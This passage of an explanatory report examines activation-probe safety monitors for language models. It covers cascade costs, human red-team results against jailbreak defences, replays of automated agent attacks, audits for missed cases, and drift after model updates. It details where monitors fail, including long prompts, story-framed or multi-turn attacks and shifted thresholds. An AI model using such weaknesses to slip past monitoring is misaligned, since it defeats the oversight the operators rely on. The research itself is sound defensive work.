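In production traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals.

Using a probe saves compute mainly in the first stage. Suppose that running the second classifier on every exchange takes 100 units of compute. In Anthropic's previous cascade, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much, or 33 units, and the second stage examined about 10% of exchanges, which took another 10. With a probe as the first stage, that stage takes almost no compute and the second takes about 5.5 units. The total falls from 43 to 5.5, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. They also report a 40-fold reduction compared with an older single-classifier design, but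 part of that came from a second-stage classifier that uses less compute and from other engineering.

#### Attacks by people

In the most important test, participants were paid to break the system by finding a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as full as those an unprotected model would give. They had tested three earlier designs in much the same way.

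| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

After an estimated 1,736 hours of work, participants had found one high-risk vulnerability in the probe-based system, and it took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a strategy that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. Participants faced the working system and could change their approach when it blocked them, which is not possible in a test on recorded attacks.

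The new system's rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest in the table, but it rests on a single event. If the system had been no better than the first one in the table, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The difference from the cascade of two language models could easily be due to chance. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds. The evidence supports fairly well the conclusion that the probe cut the cost about eightfold without an obvious loss of protection, but it is less certain that the probe improved protection.

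No participant in the paid programme found a strategy that worked against the cascade of two language models on all the questions, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A programme's failure to find such a strategy is therefore limited evidence that none exists. The probe-based system might be more robust, or the same experts might not have tested it yet.

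Cunningham and colleagues contrast their probe-based system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of an earlier published system, but the differences in their own table are smaller. The probe-based system refuses slightly more often than the cascade it replaced, at 0.050% of exchanges compared with 0.036%. That is 140 more refusals per million exchanges, but the new system uses about an eighth of the cascade's compute.

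#### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues, at a different developer, reached a similar conclusion for cyberattacks. Pairing a probe with a language model that received a written instruction gave them the best accuracy while using little compute. Their probes score only the user's prompt, so they use less information than a system that also scores the reply. Known jailbreaks still got past every method they tested more than 1% of the time. The results for this pairing are more convincing for weapons than for cyberattacks.

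### Replaying successful attacks

Alfano and colleagues measured how many of the attacks that had already beaten the model's own safeguards the Iris probe would have caught. This is close to the quantity in the formula, although the probe has no second stage. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, had tried to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours. Of its 15,507 attacks, 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded.

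Alfano and colleagues ran the recorded conversations through the probe, using the threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions. The probe flagged 1,171 of the successful attacks before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. That left 87 unflagged, so the attack success rate fell to 0.56%, or to 0.72% if only alarms before the answer count. Almost all of these alarms would therefore have come in time to prevent any harmful output, unlike many of the first alarms in the probe's main test.

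The probe caught 93% of the successful attacks, which reduced the success rate per attack by a factor of 15. The number of behaviours an attacker could obtain at least once fell by a factor of less than 5, from 77 of the 88 to 16, because Shade made about 176 attacks per behaviour and needed only one success that the probe missed. The success rate per attack is the relevant measure if the harm is a nuisance that grows with every success, while the number of behaviours is more relevant if a single success is enough to do serious damage.

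The 87 misses fell in only 16 of the 88 behaviours, whereas about 55 would have had at least one if the misses had fallen at random. The probe therefore seems to have particular weaknesses. This is encouraging for a developer who can find and fix them, but it undermines the calculation that treats every attempt as having an independent 7% chance of being missed.

The replay probably overstates the protection in live use. Shade attacked Beam without the probe and got no feedback from it, so it did not tailor its attacks to evade the probe. Alfano and colleagues state that they measured how well the monitor intercepts recorded attacks, not how attackers adapt to it. They also count every flagged attack as blocked, which assumes 100% coverage and a response that always succeeds. The probe's training data included other agent sessions from Gray Swan, so the attacks may have resembled that data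 more than an unrelated attacker's would.

The success rate does not account for false alarms. At this threshold, the probe flagged about 5% of harmless test sessions overall and about 19% of those from Gray Swan, though the 19% estimate is very uncertain because it comes from few sessions.

### OpenAI's layers

The system OpenAI described in October 2026 applies the same idea to OpenAI's own agents. A case goes through four automated stages, starting with activation probes, before it reaches people.

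Each stage in a chain can miss harmful cases, so a longer chain tends to lose more of them. If each of the four stages examined only what the previous one had escalated, and passed on 95% of the harmful cases it received, people would see 81% of all harmful cases. Later stages cannot recover a case that the probes never flagged, and their results would not show that it was missed.

Random audits can find such cases. The Japanese news site Gigazine reported that OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to review. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods for evaluating the system, along with red-teaming and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The developer knows which recorded and simulated cases are harmful, so it can calculate a detection rate directly. But that rate only covers incidents that someone has already noticed or imagined, while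 a random sample of live traffic can turn up incidents that no one has.

### What a random audit can prove

Suppose a monitor examines a million sessions and raises 10,000 alarms, of which 90 are correct. Reviewers then examine a random 49,500 (5%) of the 990,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing harmful. The monitor could still have missed a substantial share of the harmful sessions, because reviewers did not examine the other 940,500.

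If the monitor had missed K harmful sessions, each would have had a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the audit would have found none of them with probability of about 0.95ᴷ. This falls below 5% only when K reaches 59, so at the usual 95% confidence, the audit can't rule out about 60 missed sessions. If the monitor caught 90 sessions and missed 60, its detection rate would be 60%.

The result seems poor for nearly 50,000 reviews because almost all of them were bound to go to harmless sessions. To show that the monitor detects at least 90% of harmful sessions, the operator would have to rule out 11 or more misses. That would require reviewing about 24% of the unflagged traffic, or 236,000 sessions, and again finding no harmful ones.

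Reviewers may also miss harmful sessions. If they recognized only half of those they read, each harmful session the system missed would have a 2.5% chance of being found instead of 5%. An audit that found nothing would then be compatible with about 118 missed sessions and a detection rate of 43%. Reviewing 49,500 sessions at five minutes each would take people more than 4,000 hours, so an operator will be inclined to have a language model do the first pass. If that model resembles the one that reviews the alarms, it may overlook the same cases, and the audit would then overstate the detection rate.

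An audit that finds harmful sessions gives a rough estimate of their total number. If a 5% sample contains three, the estimate is about 60, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 175. The corresponding range for the detection rate is 34% to 88%.

Operators can tighten this estimate in two ways. The simpler is to run the audit for longer. If the same audit ran for 20 weeks, with a million sessions and 90 correct alarms each week, and still found no harmful session that the monitor had missed, the upper limit on misses would be about 60 for the whole period. With 1,800 correct alarms, that implies a detection rate of at least 97%. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful session they read, and that neither the traffic nor the monitored model changes much over the 20 weeks.

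The other way is to review more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. An operator could spend 25,000 reviews on the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions and the remaining 24,500 on the other 940,000. Reviewers would probably find more harm this way. But the sample of low-scoring sessions would shrink to 2.6%, and if reviewers found no harm in it, there could still be about 113 misses among those sessions instead of 60. This audit is therefore least likely to catch harmful sessions that the monitor scored far below the threshold.

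### What developers publish

Developers most often publish the quantities that are easiest to measure: detection on labelled test cases, false alarms on harmless ones, and the computation needed to run the monitor. Cunningham and colleagues also report the share of production traffic that their system escalated and refused. They do not say how many of the refused exchanges were harmful, or how many harmful exchanges were not refused. Alfano and colleagues report detection rates, the timing of the first alarm and the delay that the probe adds, all from recorded sessions and a benchmark. They give no figures for what happened after an alarm in live use.

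The largest gap in the evidence is how many harmful cases monitors miss on live traffic. When OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents in March 2026, it acknowledged that it had not measured the monitor's false negatives, the harmful cases that raise no alarm. It did report that the monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with other cases. That is a useful check, but employees report only what they notice, and conspicuous misbehaviour is probably also the easiest kind for a monitor to detect. The audits that OpenAI listed in October could help close this gap if the company publishes the sample size, what the reviewers found and how often they overlook a planted case.

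The detection rate is needed to estimate how often a model misbehaves, as well as how much harm the monitor prevents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal deployment as one of the ways the company measures how its models behave. A count of incidents used for this purpose has to be adjusted for those the monitor missed. Ninety detected incidents suggest that about 100 occurred if the monitor's detection rate is 90%, and about 150 if it is 60%. A lower count for a new model may mean that the model misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more incidents.

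## Why do measured error rates change after deployment?

A monitor's error rates hold only for the inputs and the model on which the developer measured them. After deployment, users may send text unlike the test data, or the developer may update the model. Either change alters the activations and can push scores across the threshold, even if the threshold stays the same. People and models may also learn to avoid triggering the monitor, in which case the earlier error rates no longer apply.

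### Inputs unlike the training data

Kramár and colleagues designed their Gemini tests to differ from the data they used to train the probes and set the thresholds. They set each threshold using only short prompts, which were either attacks or harmless prompts unrelated to coding, and then tested the probes on nine other sets.

Four of these sets were harmless: ordinary coding prompts, questions about cybersecurity, longer conversations about cybersecurity, and coding requests attached to whole repositories. The prompts with repositories averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The other five sets contained attacks: short requests, conversations that gradually turn malicious, requests placed among large amounts of code, known jailbreaks, and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The usual training data included multi-turn conversations but no very long prompts, jailbreaks or stories.

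| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| MultiMax (highest value per head) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention pooling, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The probes in the first two rows do reasonably well on short prompts but miss most attacks in long ones, because harmless code dilutes the signal. They raise almost no false alarms on long prompts, so an operator who watched only the alarms would see nothing wrong. MultiMax catches nearly all the long attacks but flags many more harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected the design in the fourth row, which keeps both missed attacks and false alarms low without training on long prompts.

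Adding long prompts to the training data fixed ordinary attention pooling about equally well, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory and the software had to keep moving them in and out.

Neither fix solved the other problems. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations, and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29% of the multi-turn attacks and 36% of the stories. Text monitors also did worse on unfamiliar inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of short attacks and 21% of the stories, and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55% of long attacks.

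These figures are rough, and Kramár and colleagues warn that many of their results have wide error bars. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and resampled the results to see how often one design would beat another. The selected probe beat the mean-pooled linear probe every time, but it beat a design found by automated search only 51% of the time. The results support choosing a design that handles long prompts, but they don't show which of those designs is best.

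The starting point that did best on validation data was often far from the best on test data. Operators face the same difficulty because they must choose a probe and a threshold before seeing the traffic the monitor will score.

### Probes that learn the style of a dataset

A change in phrasing can matter as much as a change in length. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe to separate one collection of harmful requests from one collection of harmless ones. Accuracy was almost always above 98% on new examples from the same two collections, but much lower on other collections. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B detected 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, and it flagged 14% of harmless prompts from a third collection. None of the probes for seven models detected more than 44% of either harmful collection, and those for the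 largest models did no better.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless without changing their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on AdvBench still flagged 79% of these harmless requests, but only 4% after GPT-4o rephrased them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

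These experiments are a hard test for probes. The training data contained only one harmful and one harmless collection, so a probe could learn to separate them by any consistent difference, including style. The main experiments also used only the last token's activation in the final layer, and probes that use one token did badly in the high-stakes study too. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored above 95% on most of the original tests. A probe could therefore pass those tests without detecting anything beyond wording, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

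Probes trained on varied data can still perform worse on data from new sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 collections containing 105,000 examples of attacks and harmless text. In the usual test, which trains on some examples from every collection and tests on the rest, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then trained on 17 collections and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. The AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the AUROC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower in the second test than in the first.

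Most of these collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could often get the answer right by recognizing where an example came from. Recognizing the source would be easy, since a classifier using features of the activations identified it for 96.6% of examples. However, the gap was also large for collections that mixed harmful and harmless examples, and standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing the directions that identify a collection, did not close it. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, say that the earlier study did not find that these shortcuts caused the gap. Some of the missing collections may have contained unfamiliar kinds of attack.

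Whatever the cause, an operator who expects new kinds of input should hold out whole sources for testing instead of random examples. The resulting estimate is still limited by the variety of sources. The estimate also doesn't show that a text monitor would do better. In Fomin's comparison at equal false-positive rates, the probes detected more attacks hidden in documents and tool outputs than several text classifiers did.

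David and Fomin found that a form of prompted probing is a partial remedy. After the user's message, the software adds a short instruction asking the model to classify the message. The probe scores the activations at the end of this instruction, which the software then discards so that it can't affect the reply. In tests that held out whole collections, this method improved the AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection. The average gain varied by model, up to 0.04. On HarmBench, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

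Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign", so the instruction seems to help by prompting the model to classify the message, whatever the labels. But a better ranking doesn't correct the threshold. David and Fomin describe their gain as an improvement in ranking, not calibration, so an operator would still need to check the false-positive rate on new inputs. In Gao's agent test, a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false positives produced 20% on tasks that differed from the calibration tasks.

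### Updates to the monitored model

Even if users keep sending the same prompts, a new version of the model will compute different activations for them. Developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on new examples. They also quantize models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested both kinds of update on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained probes on the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that the model should refuse. Duan then measured the AUROC of the unchanged probes after up to twelve updates. The tests covered 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training run.

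Duan called an AUROC fall of 0.05 or more a big drop. Big drops occurred in 1% to 3% of cases after quantization and 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. The personal-information monitor had a big drop in 57% of all cases, compared with 8% for the refusal monitor. Retraining a sample of probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updated activations still contained most of the information, but the probes' old weights no longer extracted it well.

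Duan also recorded the detection rate at 1% false positives, which fell by a median of 10 percentage points for the harmful-request monitor. This figure assumes the false-positive rate is still 1%, but an update can change that rate. The figure is also noisy, because each test had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so 1% is only one or two false positives.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied 16 updates to public models, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 test cells. In each cell they trained a linear probe to detect harmful prompts and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless ones. They then ran the same prompts through the updated model without changing the probe or the threshold.

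The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in one. It rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when a monitor for the base version of Mistral-7B, which had been trained only to continue text, was applied to the version trained to follow instructions. In a million harmless sessions, that rise would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000. Yet the AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that cell and changed by no more than that in any other.

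The table shows five other updates. A ratio of 1 would mean that the false-positive rate had not changed.

| Update | False positives, after ÷ before | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% | 43% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
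| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

When the false-positive rate rises, detection rises too, as if someone had lowered the threshold. The shift in the last row is more dangerous because an operator would see far fewer alarms and might conclude that the new version attracted less misuse, when the monitor was missing 63% of harmful prompts instead of 26%.

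Users whose harmless prompts sound dangerous may suffer most from a rise in false alarms. A probe at a middle layer flagged 5% of safe prompts with alarming wording before the large Mistral update and 48% after it.

Most of the large changes came from updates that operators of public chatbots are less likely to make. In Shire and Kim's first group of nine updates, eight went from a base model to one trained to follow instructions, and the other went from one base model to another. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. In the second group, eight of the nine updates started from a model already trained to follow instructions. Across those eight, the rate at least doubled in one, fell by more than half in one, and changed by smaller factors in the other six. Shire and Kim warn against attributing the difference to the kind of update, because the two groups also differed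 in their data and in how the software presented prompts to the model. They also tested only open models with up to 9 billion parameters.

### Why the threshold fails when the ranking doesn't

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more cases, both harmful and harmless, exceed a fixed threshold.

Suppose a monitor's scores on harmless inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33, which about 1% of these scores exceed. If an update raises the mean to 0.5, the threshold is only 1.83 above the mean, and 3.4% of the scores exceed it. If the standard deviation also rises to 1.2, the threshold is 1.83 / 1.2 = 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, and 6.4% exceed it.

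Suppose harmful scores have a mean of 3 and a spread of 1, and the update changes them in the same way. The table shows what happens if the threshold stays at 2.33.

| Change to every score | False positives | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Add 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.2, then add 0.5 | 6.4% | 93% | 0.983 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |

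Shire and Kim tested whether such changes account for what happened in real updates. Their calculation doesn't assume a bell curve. It takes each harmless prompt's old score x and converts it to

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) σ₁ / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and spread of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and spread afterwards. The share of converted scores above the old threshold should then match the new false-positive rate. Because it uses only the mean and the spread, Shire and Kim call this a two-moment model.

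Predictions for the second group of updates were recorded before that group was scored. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the full calculation matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases. Shifting the mean alone did so in 73.0%. Many of these cases were easy because the rate had barely moved. In the 22 cases where it had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full calculation succeeded in 77% and the mean alone in 41%. The account therefore explains most of the large changes, but it can't forecast a change before the update exists because it needs scores from the updated model.

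The type of fine-tuning also affected how much the false-positive rate changed. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and, separately, on data meant to make it safer. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times its target with one of the safety datasets. They suggest that safety training moved harmless prompts towards the harmful side of the probe's direction. They trained only once on each dataset, so the difference needs to be replicated. If it is, updates intended to make a model safer could be especially likely to change its monitor's error rates.

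None of the 18 cells would have counted as stale under Duan's AUROC criteria. In a larger set of 156 cases across many layers, a rule based on those criteria flagged only 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A check based on the mean and spread of scores on harmless inputs flagged 92% of them and correctly did not flag 90% of the other cases.

Duan may still be right about fine-tuning. AUROC fell by a median of about 0.04 in Duan's fine-tuned models and about 0.01 in Shire and Kim's. The two studies used different models, data and training, and nobody has established which of these explains the gap. A large fall in AUROC is a reason to repair or retrain the probe, but the old threshold may no longer be suitable even if AUROC holds steady.

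### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair is to reset the threshold using the same harmless prompts that originally set it. After an update, the operator runs them through the new model, scores them with the old probe, and chooses the threshold that 1% of the new scores reach. With 1,000 prompts, that is the tenth-highest score. The prompts are already known to be harmless, so nobody has to label them.

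Shire and Kim reset the threshold in each of the nine cells in their first group. Averaged over 200 random divisions of the prompts, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. An operator resets the threshold only once, so the rate can land further from the target. With a 1% target and 1,000 independent prompts, the true rate after one reset could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. To be 95% confident that it was at most 1%, the operator would have to set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth and accept fewer detections.

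Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. On one dataset, the monitor detected 40% of harmful prompts before the large Mistral update. After the update, it detected 79% at the old threshold and 35% at the reset one. On the other dataset tested with this update, detection fell from 71% before the update to 63% after the reset. In the other seven cells, detection after the reset was close to its earlier level or higher. An operator who also keeps a set of labelled harmful prompts can measure the new rate, but recovering lost detections at the same false-positive rate requires a better probe.

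The operator must also keep the stored prompts where outsiders can't alter them, and the prompts must resemble current traffic. If users have begun sending much longer prompts, a threshold that was reset using old, short ones may still be wrong.

Recalibrating on recent traffic would solve this problem but create another, because some of that traffic is harmful. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the share of traffic above the threshold constant. It worked when 1% of the prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, detection on one of the datasets fell to between 20% and 23%, roughly half its earlier level. Harmful prompts took up more of the fixed number of alarms, which raised the threshold, so a monitor recalibrated this way would become less sensitive as misuse increased.

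#### Repairing the probe

If the ranking has also deteriorated, the operator can try mapping the new model's activations to the old model's so that the old probe can be used on them. Duan fitted such a map by running the same unlabelled prompts through both models. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that such maps don't reliably correct the false-positive rate. One type of map left the rate wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13. The operator would still have to check the threshold and probably reset it.

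Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, change what the probe measures so that it depends less on a particular model. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and give the probe the angles between an input's activations and each anchor's. After an update, the operator runs the anchors through the new model, and the old probe can use the new angles without retraining.

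These probes kept more of their accuracy than standard ones after fine-tuning and quantization, and some also worked on a different model. In one safety test, the average AUROC was 0.949 on the model used for training and 0.864 on others. But transfer can fail. Probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than chance, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses in the detection rate at 10% false positives than in the AUROC, so an operator can't assume that a transferred probe will work at the old threshold.

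#### Finding out which change is responsible

An operator who notices a sudden change in the number of alarms can run the stored harmless prompts through the current model. These prompts are the same as before, so a different false-positive rate suggests that the model or the software around it has changed. If the rate is the same, the traffic has probably changed.

Some failures barely change the number of alarms. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, the false-positive rate is 1%, and a new style of request cuts detection from 90% to 30%. In a million sessions, the number of alarms falls from 10,089 to 10,029, a difference that ordinary variation would hide. Retesting the monitor on the stored prompts would give the same result as before, because none of them are in the new style. To find the missed cases, the operator has to label new traffic that the monitor didn't flag.

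## Does an accurate monitor show what its signal means?

High accuracy doesn't show exactly what a probe detects. A developer trains a probe to separate two sets of examples and names it after the labels, so a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests becomes a "harm probe". But the two sets may differ in several ways, and the probe can be equally accurate on similar data whichever difference it detects. An operator who knew exactly what the probe detects could predict which new inputs it would miss.

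### Many directions fit the same examples

Suppose a model's activations contain two features. One is 1 if a request concerns a dangerous topic, such as explosives, and 0 otherwise. The other is 1 if the person wants to cause harm and 0 otherwise. A linear probe computes

score = a × topic + b × intent

In the training data, every harmful request concerns a dangerous topic and every harmless one concerns something else, such as cooking, so the two features always agree. If their weights are a and b, harmful examples score a + b and harmless ones score 0. Any weights that add up to 1 therefore give identical, perfect scores on the training data and on any test set built the same way.

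The probes give different scores only when the two features have different values. If a chemistry teacher asks why a certain compound is unstable, the topic feature is 1 and the intent feature is 0, so the score is a, the weight on the topic feature. This can be anywhere from 0 to 1, or outside that range if one of the weights is negative.

| Weights (topic, intent) | Harmful, dangerous topic | Harmless, ordinary topic | Harmless, dangerous topic | Harmful, ordinary topic |
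|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.8, only the probe in the last row classifies all four cases correctly. No number of additional training examples would help the developer find that probe if topic and intent agree in every example.

Training still produces a single set of weights, which depends on how strongly each feature appears in the activations. Suppose a dangerous topic adds 3 to one number in the activation, and harmful intent adds 1 to another. If we use the difference in means as the weights, they are (3, 1). A harmful training request has the activation (3, 1) and scores 10, while the teacher's question has (3, 0) and scores 9. If we rescale the scores so that the harmful request gets 1, the teacher's question gets 0.9, as in the second row. Logistic regression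 with the usual penalty on large weights finds the same direction, and neither method takes into account which feature the developer wanted to detect.

Real activations leave far more room for probes to differ. With 200 training examples and 4,096 numbers per activation, there are at least 3,896 independent ways to change a probe's weights without changing any training score. *DirectProbe* (2021) uses the older term "version space" for the set of all classifiers that fit the same labelled examples, and notes that a wider gap between the two groups leaves room for more of them. A wide gap also makes new examples of the same kind easier to classify. So on the tasks where probes do best, accuracy can be least informative about which direction matters.

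*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports two quite different "harm directions" in each of four small models. One was computed from the highest value that each number in the activation reached anywhere in the prompt, and the other from the last token's activation alone. The directions were about 73° apart, where 90° would mean no overlap. Yet each worked well on the other's kind of activation, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) reports that different directions can similarly work when researchers add them to activations to change what a model writes.

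Fewer directions seem to work once a developer has chosen the method. When Llorente-Saguer removed the direction that the highest-value method had found and trained a new one on what remained, the AUROC averaged only 0.60. So each method finds a fairly definite direction, but that does not justify calling it the model's concept of harm.

### Confounds in real training data

A confound is a feature that accompanies the target in the training data, as topic accompanies intent in the example. Some confounds are trivial. Llorente-Saguer trained on harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless instructions from Alpaca, both public datasets. The AdvBench requests all end in a full stop and the Alpaca instructions mostly don't, so checking only the final punctuation would separate them almost perfectly, and a probe on the last token could do this. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training,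 which is easy once someone has noticed the problem.

Topic and intent are harder to separate. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) ran a test very close to the toy case. Schwarz trained probes for five models on 100 examples from each of the same two collections. The probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.996 at separating other AdvBench requests from harmless prompts that merely contain alarming words. Schwarz then tried them on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair shared a topic and had similar wording, but one asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. For instance, one might involve deploying a piece of malware and the other analysing it while responding to an attack.

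On these pairs the AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe for one Llama model flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, so the probes detected more than topic. Their scores fit the second row of the table, where intent adds a little to a score that depends mostly on topic. Schwarz also tried three other kinds of classifier on the same activations, which flagged fewer harmless requests but detected only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

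When Schwarz trained on the pairs themselves, the probes recovered the distinction in all three models tested. The activations had already contained the information, but probes could fit the first training set without using it. Classifiers that used only the words of the request also did worse on the pairs, so the problem isn't limited to activations. The exact rates may not carry over to real traffic, because language models wrote the pairs, Schwarz labelled them by hand, and two of the five models were versions that other people had altered to stop them refusing requests.

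Training data that controls for vocabulary can still leave other confounds. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a collection in which harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. On kinds of XSTest prompt not seen in training, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, so they had learned something beyond vocabulary. But on prompts from other collections, the lead shrank to as little as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

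### Three claims about a signal

Suppose a probe for harmful intent passes every test of this kind. Its developer might then make any of three claims:

- **Readability:** information about intent can be recovered from the activations.
- **Representation:** the model represents intent.
- **Use:** the model relies on that representation when it acts.

When a monitor detects a property accurately on new examples, with known confounds controlled, that is good evidence that the property can be read from the model's activations. Belinkov thinks probing can show how easily a property can be extracted, especially compared with other properties or models. To find out whether the model uses the property, researchers have to intervene in the activations and see what changes.

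Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can read information from a network even when that information doesn't help the network do its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 80% to 83% for networks trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%.

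Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. These networks were much simpler than a modern language model, which probably does use tense. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can recover information that doesn't help with the task a network was trained on.

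Philosophers disagree about what representation requires. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for activations to represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform a task, and they can misrepresent it. Smoke carries information about a fire but can't misrepresent it, whereas a map can misrepresent a place, for instance by showing a bridge that has fallen down. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition and argues that tying representation to particular tasks makes the idea less general.

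By Harding's standard, a developer who claims that a model represents intent is also claiming that the model uses that information. But the model might use the information to predict the next word without it affecting whether the model refuses. A claim about use therefore has to name the behaviour that the information affects.

Misrepresentation also affects what counts as an error. Suppose a model wrongly represents the chemistry teacher as a bomb-maker and the probe raises an alarm. The alarm is false if the probe is meant to detect harmful requests, but correct if it is meant to detect requests the model represents as harmful. Only cases where the model is mistaken can distinguish these two probes, and a capable model may make few such mistakes on a standard test.

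### What control tasks rule out

An accurate probe does not even prove that a property is readable from the activations, because a probe with enough weights can memorize its training labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this memorization. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so every "dog" might be tagged as a verb. No rule connects words to their random tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing the tag for each word.

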